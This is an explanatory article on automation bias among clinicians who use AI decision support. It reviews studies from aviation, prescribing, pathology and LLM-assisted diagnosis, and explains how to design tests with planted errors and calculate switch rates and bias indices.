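# Automation bias among clinicians who use AI advice, and how to measure it

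## What automation bias is and how AI advice reaches clinicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. For example, a doctor shows automation bias when she accepts a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram without looking at the trace. Agreeing with correct advice after a fair look at the evidence is not automation bias. These systems are usually right, and the harm occurs when the system is wrong and the clinician misses available evidence against its output.

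In medicine, automated advice usually comes from clinical decision support, which is software that warns about a prescription, reads a trace or an image, estimates a risk or suggests a diagnosis. Artificial intelligence (AI) has expanded what this software can do and changed the clinician's role. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift from making decisions to reviewing AI output, with the clinician as the final check. This arrangement assumes that people review machine output effectively and consistently, and AHRQ warns that they do not always do so. Psychologists raised the same concern about pilots decades earlier.

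### From the cockpit to the clinic

By the mid-1990s, flight computers calculated fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed faults and recommended decisions. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) already treated automation bias as a problem that needed countermeasures. The definition later researchers kept comes from *Automation Bias*, their experiment with pilots of "glass cockpits", which have computer displays instead of dials. They described how people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

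Some of the most useful early data come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates at a desktop flight simulator. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on work with Mosier. The students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that needed action and gave wrong directions on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

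Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave wrong directions, students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and only one student followed none. A belief that the aid was infallible cannot explain these errors, because students guessed that it was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. The aid also improved overall performance. Students who had it got 88.67 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for the rest.

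Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the study as cause for alarm about cockpit design, but a sample of undergraduates earning course credit is weak support for that conclusion. The study's count of missed events is stronger evidence than its count of errors made by following the aid (3.92), because only the missed events can be compared with a group that had no aid. That group could not make the second kind of error, so the 3.92 has no baseline.

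In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed evidence from several fields, focusing on healthcare. They retrieved 13,821 papers and kept 74. They found that most studies showed better overall performance with decision support, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, put the rates in that review at 6% to 11% across medical specialties, and found a rate of about 7% in their own experiment with 28 pathology experts.

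### Commission errors and omission errors

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians in the study accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners that they did not need.

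An omission error occurs when a clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose a junior doctor orders two drugs that interact dangerously. The prescribing software normally warns about such pairs, but this time it shows no alert, so she signs the order.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues produced both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Every patient's list contained one plainly unsafe medicine. The software correctly flagged it in a third of the scenarios, gave no support in another third, and in the rest missed it and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. The software included a drug reference, and the researchers told the students to double-check alerts against it.

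| Support from the software | Unsafe medicine missed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues report the first difference as "28.7%" more errors, but it is 28.7 percentage points, a relative increase in misses of about 58%. Comparing studies requires knowing which of the two measures each paper uses. Without support, the students missed almost half of the unsafe medicines, so most of the misses under wrong support could have happened anyway, and only the excess is evidence of automation bias. The evidence is much clearer for withheld medicines because the baseline error rate is low. The participants were students rather than practising clinicians, and the patients were simulated, so errors could not cause harm.

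Omission errors are also harder to notice on a ward, because when no alert appears, nobody has a reason to look back. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If so, omission errors may also be the most common.

### Three biases that look similar

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. It concerns attention over time, whereas automation bias concerns how someone reaches a particular decision. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. The two ideas overlap heavily in omission errors. A radiologist who has stopped watching and one who assumes a scan is clear because the software flagged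 nothing will both miss the tumour, and the record of the case will look the same. Commission errors distinguish the two better, because some people make these errors after looking at everything they needed, which lax monitoring cannot explain. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier work that describes this as "looking but not seeing".

Anchoring means staying close to the first value seen, whether or not it comes from a machine. Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate shown. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate. Suppose a pathologist first says 40%, then sees an AI estimate of 70% and writes 55%. The AI's estimate has shifted her answer by 15 percentage points, even though she didn't adopt it. Some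 researchers count anchoring as part of automation bias, but it is better to measure them separately, since a colleague's estimate or last month's report could have shifted her answer in the same way.

In confirmation bias, the clinician favours information that agrees with a belief she already holds. If she suspects pneumonia and the AI output also points to pneumonia, she may scrutinise that output less than she should. If pneumonia is wrong, her final answer is an error that matches the advice, as in a commission error, but she believed it before she saw the advice. A researcher who records only final answers cannot tell the two apart, but one who also records what the clinician thought before the advice can.

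### Terms used in measurement

A study of automation bias therefore needs a known right answer and, ideally, a first answer from the clinician. Researchers often secure the known answer by deliberately putting a mistake, called a planted error, into the advice. They can then calculate the harmful switch rate, which is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the clinician changed to the wrong answer. The helpful switch rate is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the clinician changed to the right answer.

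A clinician can also err by rejecting correct advice, which is called under-reliance, or algorithm aversion when the adviser is a machine. A fair test should measure this too, because a clinician who ignores every recommendation would have a harmful switch rate of zero but would gain nothing from good advice.

An automation bias index is a single number for how strongly wrong AI advice pulls clinicians away from right answers. There are several formulas and no standard one, so readers can't tell from the name which formula a study used. A source comparison gives clinicians the same advice under two labels, AI and human colleague. Without this comparison, a high harmful switch rate might only show that clinicians follow advice regardless of who gives it.

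### What a clinician has to check

AHRQ plausibly links automation bias to time pressure and high workload, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In the pathology study, time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. Interruptions made no detectable difference in the prescribing study.

Lyell and colleagues suggest that automation bias may also depend on how complex it is to check that the automation is working correctly, with the burden adding up across simultaneous tasks. Their own results offer little support for this, since scenarios with 17 pieces of patient information produced no more automation bias than scenarios with six. But the drug reference was equally easy to reach in both, so the experiment varied how much there was to read more than how hard it was to find the correct information. In another study, Lyell, Coiera and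 Magrabi used viewing time as a sign of checking. People checked less when they had decision support, and when the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors. This association does not prove that checking less caused the errors.

Some forms of AI advice take much more effort to check than others. The simplest form is a label or score on an image, such as a box around a suspicious patch on a mammogram or a percentage of tumour cells. The evidence is on the same screen, so the clinician can judge the marked area directly, but she has to examine the unmarked areas just as carefully. She also has to consider whether the image resembles those used to train the system, and she usually cannot check this herself. Such advice can be very good. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish randomised trial in which AI-supported reading raised breast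 cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened.

A written answer with citations takes more work to check. It comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces fluent written answers. The clinician has to establish that each cited paper exists, that it supports the sentence attached to it, and that its patients resemble her own. She also has to consider what the answer leaves out, which the citations won't show. Fluent prose and a list of references might make these checks seem unnecessary, and that possibility needs to be tested separately.

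Access to a strong model does not guarantee a better diagnosis. Sánchez found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Physicians may have scored below the model because they relied on it too little, but other explanations are possible. Clinicians' confidence is also not a reliable sign that they are right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues with difficult eye cases, in which conversational AI raised clinicians' confidence even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

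Agentic AI plans several steps and uses tools, such as record or literature search, before it answers or acts. Suppose a doctor asks such a system for the dose of a blood thinner. It takes a kidney test result from the patient's record, finds a guideline, then calculates and recommends a dose. If the kidney result dates from before the patient fell ill, every later step can be correct and the dose can still be dangerous. To find the error, the doctor has to go back through the steps, see which records and results the system used, and work out what else it should have opened. Reading the recommendation or checking the guideline will not reveal it. Going through the steps properly can take nearly as much work as making the decision from scratch, which removes much of the reason for using the system.

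There is reason to be cautious about relying on a system's good track record instead of these checks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the abilities of leading general-purpose AI systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones. A clinician who has watched a system solve a hard case has therefore learned less than she might think about whether it will get the next easy one right. The report lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, and unexamined deference to a machine fits that category.

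### How many clinicians use these tools

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023 (AMA, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives 81% because it includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72% is the better measure of use.

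The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%, and 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. A draft of one of these documents that leaves out an allergy can lead to an omission error, just as an alert that fails to fire can.

All of these data are self-reported. The AMA also lengthened its list of applications from 15 to 17 and began to accept partial responses, so the percentages give only an approximate trend. They also don't show how often a physician who uses a tool checks its output.

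Vendors' figures need even more care. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) repeats an estimate from OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions from medical literature, that 40% of US doctors use it daily. In the AMA survey, only 39% used AI for research summaries at all. The two figures measure different things, but it would be odd for one product to have more daily users than its whole class of tool has users. There is no figure at all for agentic systems, because the AMA's chart of current uses has no category for them.

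## Building a test: what counts as bias, and how to plant errors

A clinician who changes a correct diagnosis after seeing wrong AI advice has made an error, but her decision may still have been sensible. If the tool is right more often than she is, following it will usually help her, though it will sometimes lead her to abandon a correct answer. A test of automation bias has to distinguish her from a clinician who follows the tool without thinking, and counting harmful switches isn't enough to do that.

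### When following wrong advice is reasonable

In an invented case, a patient has disease A or disease B, and the two are equally common. Working alone, the clinician is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is just as accurate on the cases the clinician gets wrong as on the others. Multiplying the accuracies gives the first column below. The second column repeats the calculation for an AI that is right only half the time.

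| Invented example | AI 90% accurate | AI 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 40% |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 8% | 40% |
| AI right, clinician wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 10% |
| AI right when they disagree | 69% (0.18/0.26) | 20% (0.10/0.50) |

Suppose a clinician is 80% accurate on her own and knows that the AI is 90% accurate. If nothing else sets one case apart from another, she should take the AI's answer whenever they disagree, which raises her accuracy to 90%. Her harmful switch rate is then 100%, because she gives up every right answer that the AI contradicts. A colleague who is also 80% accurate but ignores the AI has the best possible harmful switch rate, 0%, and her accuracy stays at 80%.

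With the weaker AI, a clinician who follows the same policy loses four right answers for each one she gains, and her accuracy falls to 50%. Under these assumptions, switching improves accuracy only when the AI is more accurate than the clinician.

Her 80% is only an average, and on some patients she will be surer, with good reason. If she is right 97% of the time on cases like this one, and the AI is still right 90% of the time, the AI will be right in only 22% of their disagreements on these cases. She should then keep her answer, even though the AI is better overall.

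The result also depends heavily on the independence assumption, and a clinician and an AI that read the same blood test will often go wrong together. If their accuracies stay at 80% and 90% but both are wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2%, they are right 91% of the time when they agree, down from 97%, so agreement should reassure the clinician less. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating the AI's advice as separate evidence when it partly repeats one's own. In the paper's mathematical model, a weak AI whose information moderately overlaps with the human's can leave the human worse off than no AI at all. No clinicians took part, so the model shows only that this can happen. That possibility is a reason for a test to measure how often clinicians and the AI go wrong on the same cases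 instead of multiplying their accuracies.

The usual definitions leave this out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such definitions lead to contradictions. Suppose people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. That suggests they relied on it too little, yet researchers often trace the lost accuracy to wrong advice that people accepted, which counts as over-reliance.

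Guo and colleagues' alternative starts from cases where the person and the AI disagree, because only those cases show whose answer she chose. Her reliance level is the probability that she takes the AI's answer in those cases. They compare it with the level of a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and picks whichever is more likely to be right. A person over-relies if her level is higher.

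She can also rely on the AI the right amount but follow it on the wrong cases. Suppose, in another invented example, that she and the AI disagree on ten cases and the AI is right on six. She follows it on six, but it is right on only three of those. She gets four of the ten right, whereas following the AI every time would have given her six. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, as distinct from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.

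The distinction mattered when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law school admission questions with AI help. Participants over-relied on the AI, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from choosing poorly which of its answers to accept.

### What to tell participants about the tool

Nobody can call a clinician's deference a mistake without knowing what she had reason to believe about the tool. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, make the point formally: when people don't know how a source produces its messages, there is no single correct amount by which they should change their minds. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process.)

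Their experiment also tested the effect of giving people that information. They asked 377 US residents to estimate, from 160 photographs of faces, the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then gave the answer "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. The researchers told about half of the participants how they had trained the AI, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each answer for people who were actually over or under 21.

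Both groups behaved similarly. They revised their judgements most when the AI contradicted a view they held strongly, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Standard models based on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, predict relatively small revisions by people who are nearly certain. So telling participants the AI's accuracy gives researchers a benchmark, but it does not make people behave accordingly. Clinicians judging patients may react differently from members of the public guessing ages for a bonus.

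A test should therefore tell participants how accurate the tool is on cases like those in the test, including the planted errors. If the tool misses disease more often than it raises false alarms, participants need both rates rather than one overall figure. They also need to know roughly how well clinicians do on such cases without help, because the answer in the invented case depended on whether the tool or the clinician was more accurate. If the instructions give the 90% accuracy from the manufacturer's validation study but half the advice in the test is wrong, a clinician who defers to the tool is acting reasonably on what she was told, yet the researcher will still record her as biased.

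The wording can also shift trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an automated aid more after being told why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. It is safer to state the numbers plainly and give everyone the same text.

This openness has a drawback, because clinicians who hear that the tool fails on three cases in ten will look for those errors. Researchers can withhold the figure, and many real tools are introduced on wards without one, but the study then measures how clinicians respond to a tool of unknown quality. Researchers should at least ask participants afterwards how accurate they thought the tool was, as Skitka did with her students.

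### Evidence within the clinician's reach

A clinician can use accuracy figures to decide what to do when she knows nothing more about the patient, but usually she does know more or could find out. Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers of technology and design researchers in Delft, therefore count a case as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine's output. They call the bias weak if she follows the output without consulting that evidence, and strong if she has seen the evidence and follows the output anyway.

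Suppose the AI recommends penicillin for a patient whose chart lists a penicillin allergy. A doctor who prescribes it without opening the allergy list shows the weak form of automation bias, and one who has read the list and still prescribes it shows the strong form. If the allergy appears only in a paper file at another hospital, the prescription is just as dangerous but is not automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise of the doctor's role could recognise the conflict with reasonable effort. They exclude evidence that is technically available but impractical to reach because of workload or bad design.

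They place Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment in the strong category. In 67 of its 560 AI-assisted estimates, experts followed advice that contradicted their own earlier estimate. This improved the answer in 29 cases and made a correct answer wrong in 38.

A reviewer of the paper by Jovchevski and colleagues objected that the experiment did not control for confidence, so the experts may have doubted their own estimates and reasonably trusted the tool more. The researchers reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, regardless of how confident the user feels. They also give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's data contained too few people with irregular gig-economy incomes like this applicant's, but he defers because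 the system has generally done well. If the decision proves wrong, it seems fair to call it biased, however unsure he was.

The example is more convincing than the argument about calibration. Jovchevski and colleagues would judge calibration by whether decisions turn out right or wrong, but the clinician with the 90%-accurate AI trusts it exactly as much as it deserves and still makes harmful switches. The 38 worsened answers therefore can't establish excessive trust by themselves. That they outnumber the 29 improved answers is stronger evidence, since deferring to a better judge should usually help. But the experts couldn't have known the balance in advance, and the AI improved their performance overall.

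The loan officer is different because he had a reason to doubt the advice in this case. The same would be true of a radiologist who followed a tool's advice on a child's scan while knowing that the tool was trained only on data from adults. A case with a good planted error also contains a reason to doubt the advice about that patient, and a competent clinician can find it.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably outperforms people on a task whose results they cannot check. Such tasks are poor tests of automation bias, because participants have good reason to follow the advice even when it is wrong.

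### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues describe a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or vignettes, for a total of 264 cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources.

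A computer assigned half the physicians to a control group, which received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The control group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

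These are large effects for physicians with that much training. How much of the 14 points is automation bias depends on the study's design choices. The same choices matter in any study that reuses the format, as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* does in a later trial of a remedy.

### Whether to record a first answer

Under the registered design of Qazi's trial, physicians do not record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, so the trial can show that one group did worse but not which physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis.

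Unfortunately, asking for a first answer changes what people do next. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Some radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image, while others had to record provisional findings first. Those who recorded findings first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their findings when it disagreed. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

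A test that asks for a first answer will therefore probably underestimate automation bias in a clinic where the AI output is on the screen from the start. It may also overestimate under-reliance, since the radiologists also kept wrong first answers. Fogliato and colleagues used a small sample and chose images on which experts tended to disagree. They also reviewed earlier experiments with members of the public and found mixed results. In one experiment, the order made no detectable difference.

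The two-week gap in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment probably made the experts less inclined to defend their first answers. But some would have changed their answers even without AI, through ordinary inconsistency, and the harmful switch rate may include some of those changes. A control group that reads the cases twice without AI would show how often this happens.

Another option is to randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the advice and compare the groups. This avoids influencing their behaviour by asking for a first answer, but researchers can't see which clinicians changed their answers after seeing the advice. If there are enough participants, it is worth combining the two methods by having a random half record a first answer, so the researchers can measure the effect of asking.

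### How many errors to plant, and how obvious to make them

Good tools are rarely wrong, which makes their errors hard to study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that used an AI's natural errors. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%). At that rate, researchers need about 1,300 observations to see 30 responses to wrong advice, compared with 60 if they plant errors in half the cases.

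The share of errors also changes how large the harm looks. In the lung trial, 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous AI prediction, which is 0.2% of all assisted observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 0.2% is the rate of harm from this tool at its current accuracy. The 10% is closer to a measure of bias because it covers only the cases in which pathologists received wrong advice.

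Qazi's 14-point gap also needs careful interpretation, because it may average cases with planted errors and cases without them. If the comparison covers all 264 cases, half the cases in the planted-error group came with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the other half would be about 28 points. That figure is a rough calculation, not a result of the trial. A physician who spotted one planted error might also have started to reject good advice, and then the groups would differ on the unaltered cases too.

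Frequent errors can also change behaviour. When half the advice in a test is wrong, as with the 50%-accurate AI of the invented case, participants may notice how often it is wrong. They would then be more suspicious than on a ward, and the test would understate the bias. Or they may never notice, because they expect ChatGPT to be as good as it usually is. Some of their deference would then be reasonable, given what they knew. The registration has no step in which physicians learn how often the recommendations are wrong, so the trial can't distinguish these possibilities.

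Test designers also have to decide how serious and how visible each error should be. The trial record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls for "subtle yet clinically significant errors" that trained doctors should be able to identify. This is the right aim, because an absurd error would fool nobody and make the tool look safe, while an error that no doctor could detect would fool everyone, and the test would then measure the difficulty of the case instead of automation bias.

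Clinicians who resemble the participants should first try the cases without advice, because the researchers' own opinion is not enough to establish that doctors can detect an error. If most reach the right diagnosis, participants can find the evidence they need. If half fail, as happened with the unsafe medicines in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the case is too hard. It also helps to record which test results and notes each participant opened, since this separates the weak form of automation bias from the strong one.

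Another limitation of planted errors is that researchers choose them, whereas an AI's natural errors may cluster in the same cases that clinicians find hard. A test meant to predict what will happen in use should also include some of the tool's real errors.

### Warm-up cases

Some researchers start with a run of correct advice so that participants come to trust the tool. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

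Starting with ten correct suggestions is realistic, since clinicians do meet a tool's errors after a period in which it has worked well. But it also gave radiologists who could tell that those suggestions were correct good reason to trust the tool too much. Someone who starts with no opinion about a tool and sees it get ten out of ten right should, by a standard formula, expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11/12). In the next 40 cases, the tool was right 70% of the time.

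It is unclear how much warm-up cases change behaviour. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which varying the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions made no difference to whether physicians accepted the later ones. We can't tell from Dratsch's experiment, because all the readers saw the same ten correct suggestions first. The simple solution is to give the warm-up to a random half of the participants. If that isn't feasible, the cases with planted errors should come in a different random order for each person, as the vignettes did in Qazi's trial, so that early trust and later suspicion don't always affect the same cases.

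### Compulsory or optional advice

Rosbach's pathologists were shown the AI's estimate, whereas Qazi's physicians could choose whether to look at the AI's advice. About 70% of the physicians in each of Qazi's two groups looked at it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Optional advice is closer to how doctors use a chatbot, and it captures the decision to consult, which is part of relying on a tool. It also makes the measured effect smaller, because the average includes physicians who never read the planted errors and so can't be misled by them. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT were unaffected, the 14-point gap would correspond to about 20 points among those who did (14.0/0.7). This estimate is rough, because a physician who consulted ChatGPT on one case may have ignored it on another.

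The fair comparison is between the groups as the computer assigned them. Comparing physicians who looked at the advice with those who didn't would mix the effect of the advice with differences between the physicians, since those who look may be less sure of the diagnosis, or more careful. Researchers who want to know how wrong advice affects someone who has read it should make everyone read it, and test separately how often people choose to.

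### What to compare wrong advice with

Qazi's control group had ChatGPT's recommendations without planted errors, and no group worked without AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), the trial's earlier registration, confirms that both groups were to have ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

The 14-point gap therefore mixes two effects. Wrong advice may have led physicians away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, which is the harm a test of automation bias is meant to measure. But the control group may also have scored higher because it got helpful advice in the three cases where the other group got wrong advice. A physician who would fail a case alone does no worse if she also fails it with wrong advice, but she still adds to the gap if good advice would have led her to the right diagnosis.

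How much this matters depends on how physicians would score without advice, which nobody measured. Suppose they score 85% on a vignette with right advice and 57% with wrong advice, matching the 28-point gap estimated above. The unaided scores below are invented.

| Unaided score (invented) | Harm from wrong advice | Lost benefit of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23 points | 5 points |
| 71% | 14 points | 14 points |
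| 60% | 3 points | 25 points |

All three rows are consistent with the same gap. Wrong advice is dangerous in the first row, but in the last, physicians with wrong advice do almost as well as they would have alone, and the main finding is that good advice is very useful. Qazi and colleagues conclude that the planted errors degraded performance by inducing automation bias. Their data show that performance was worse than with error-free advice, the comparison they framed their question around, but can't show that it was worse than with no AI.

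There is evidence for both effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made participants much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy below the unaided level. The paper reports the benefit as a tenfold increase in probability, which is impossible if participants were right more than 10% of the time without help, so the figure probably refers to odds.

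The missing score can't come from another trial either. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 trial described earlier, did include physicians without an LLM, and it found a two-point benefit from having one. If good advice had helped Qazi's participants by the same amount, nearly all of Qazi's gap would be due to harm. But the physicians and cases were different, and good advice could easily have helped Qazi's participants more.

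*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers don't measure over-reliance and check only whether people with AI do better than people without it. This comparison is a reasonable way to decide whether to buy a tool, but on its own it reveals little about bias, because average performance can improve even when the AI leads many people to change a right answer to a wrong one, as long as more changes go the other way.

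The best design has three conditions: no advice, right advice and wrong advice. Each clinician can work through some cases in each condition, with the cases rotated so that every case appears in every condition for somebody. Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had all three conditions. But only a comparison of sources can show whether wrong information from a colleague would have had the same effect.

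### Who scores the answers

When the answer is a number or a choice between two diagnoses, scoring is mechanical, but a reliable answer key is hard to make. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it, but those radiologists agreed only weakly with one another, so some of the AI answers scored as errors may have been correct. Planting an error largely avoids this problem, as long as the original answer was well established.

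Free-text reasoning has to be scored by human judges, who may mark a physician more harshly if they know she saw bad advice. In Qazi's trial, three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had written them or which group the writer was in. This blinding reduces unfairness but can't be complete. If a planted error points to an unusual diagnosis and several answers repeat it, a judge can guess which group they came from. Judges are less likely to guess if they have never seen the altered recommendations.

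The marking scheme can matter as much as the judges. In the trial's April 2025 registration, the most accurate leading diagnosis earned two points, and the remaining points went to alternative diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and next steps. A later version, from Lahore University of Management Sciences while the trial was still recruiting, gives 18 points for the most accurate leading diagnosis, nine for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one. If physicians list one finding for and one against each of three diagnoses, the leading diagnosis's share of the total rises from 2 of 23 points to 18 of 30.

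The heavier weight is defensible because patients receive treatment for the leading diagnosis. But it makes the trial's two outcomes, the overall score and the score for the leading diagnosis, measure largely the same thing, so the second adds little independent support to the first. It probably also widens the gap. A physician who reasons carefully through the evidence and then accepts the wrong diagnosis would have lost two points under the original scheme but loses more than half her marks under the later one.

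## Calculating an automation bias index

No established instrument seems to be called an "automation bias index". Researchers use other, similar names for measures of this kind, but calculate them differently. Rosbach and colleagues report an "automation bias rate", a share of all the decisions that experts made with AI. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, calculate "automation bias" as a ratio of odds. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports "behavioral automation bias" of 23.9% for an agentic AI and 27.4% for a non-agentic one, based on whether physicians trusted inaccurate outputs. Results from these three measures can't be compared directly, because they would differ even if the clinicians behaved identically.

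### An invented set of 1,000 decisions

Applying all the formulas to the same data shows how they differ. In this invented example, clinicians choose between two diagnoses 1,000 times. Each time, they record a first answer, see the AI's advice and give a final answer. The AI is wrong in half the cases. The clinicians' first answers are right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Decisions (invented) |
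|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 92 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 308 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 40 |
| Right | Right | Right | 400 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 100 |

When there are only two possible diagnoses, a clinician and an AI that are both wrong must have chosen the same one. No clinician in the example abandons an answer that the AI supports, so the table omits the two patterns in which that happens. The clinicians change 92 right answers to wrong ones and 60 wrong answers to right ones, so their accuracy falls from 80% to 76.8%.

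Their final answers match the AI's advice in 652 cases, or 65.2%. Researchers have often used this kind of agreement to measure reliance, but the clinicians already agreed with the AI in 500 of those cases before they saw its advice. Campagner and colleagues object for the same reason to every measure that ignores the clinician's first answer.

### The harmful switch rate and its denominator

In the invented data, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice 92 times. Goddard and colleagues call these switches "negative consultations". Clinicians received wrong advice after a right first answer in 400 decisions, so the harmful switch rate is 92 out of 400, or 23%. The helpful switch rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Some papers call the helpful switch rate "relative AI reliance" and, instead of the harmful switch rate, report "relative self-reliance", which is the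 share of right answers that clinicians kept despite wrong advice (77% here).

Rosbach and colleagues used a different denominator. They got 7% by dividing 38 negative consultations by all 560 assessments with AI, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The same method gives 9.2% on the invented data. The harmful switch rate among their experts must have been higher than 7%, but calculating it requires the number of assessments in which the expert was right first and the AI was wrong. If that number were 140 (an invented figure), the rate would be 27%.

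The denominator also matters when Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review. Similar percentages suggest similar behaviour only if the studies counted the same kinds of decisions and the advice was wrong at a similar rate.

When a study has no first answers, comparing clinicians who had wrong advice with clinicians who had none may still give an estimate of the rate. In the invented data, errors rise from 20% to 38.4% in the half with wrong advice. Dividing this 18.4-percentage-point increase by the 80% of answers that would have been right gives 23% again. This works only if the groups are comparable and wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer. Otherwise it gives a net figure.

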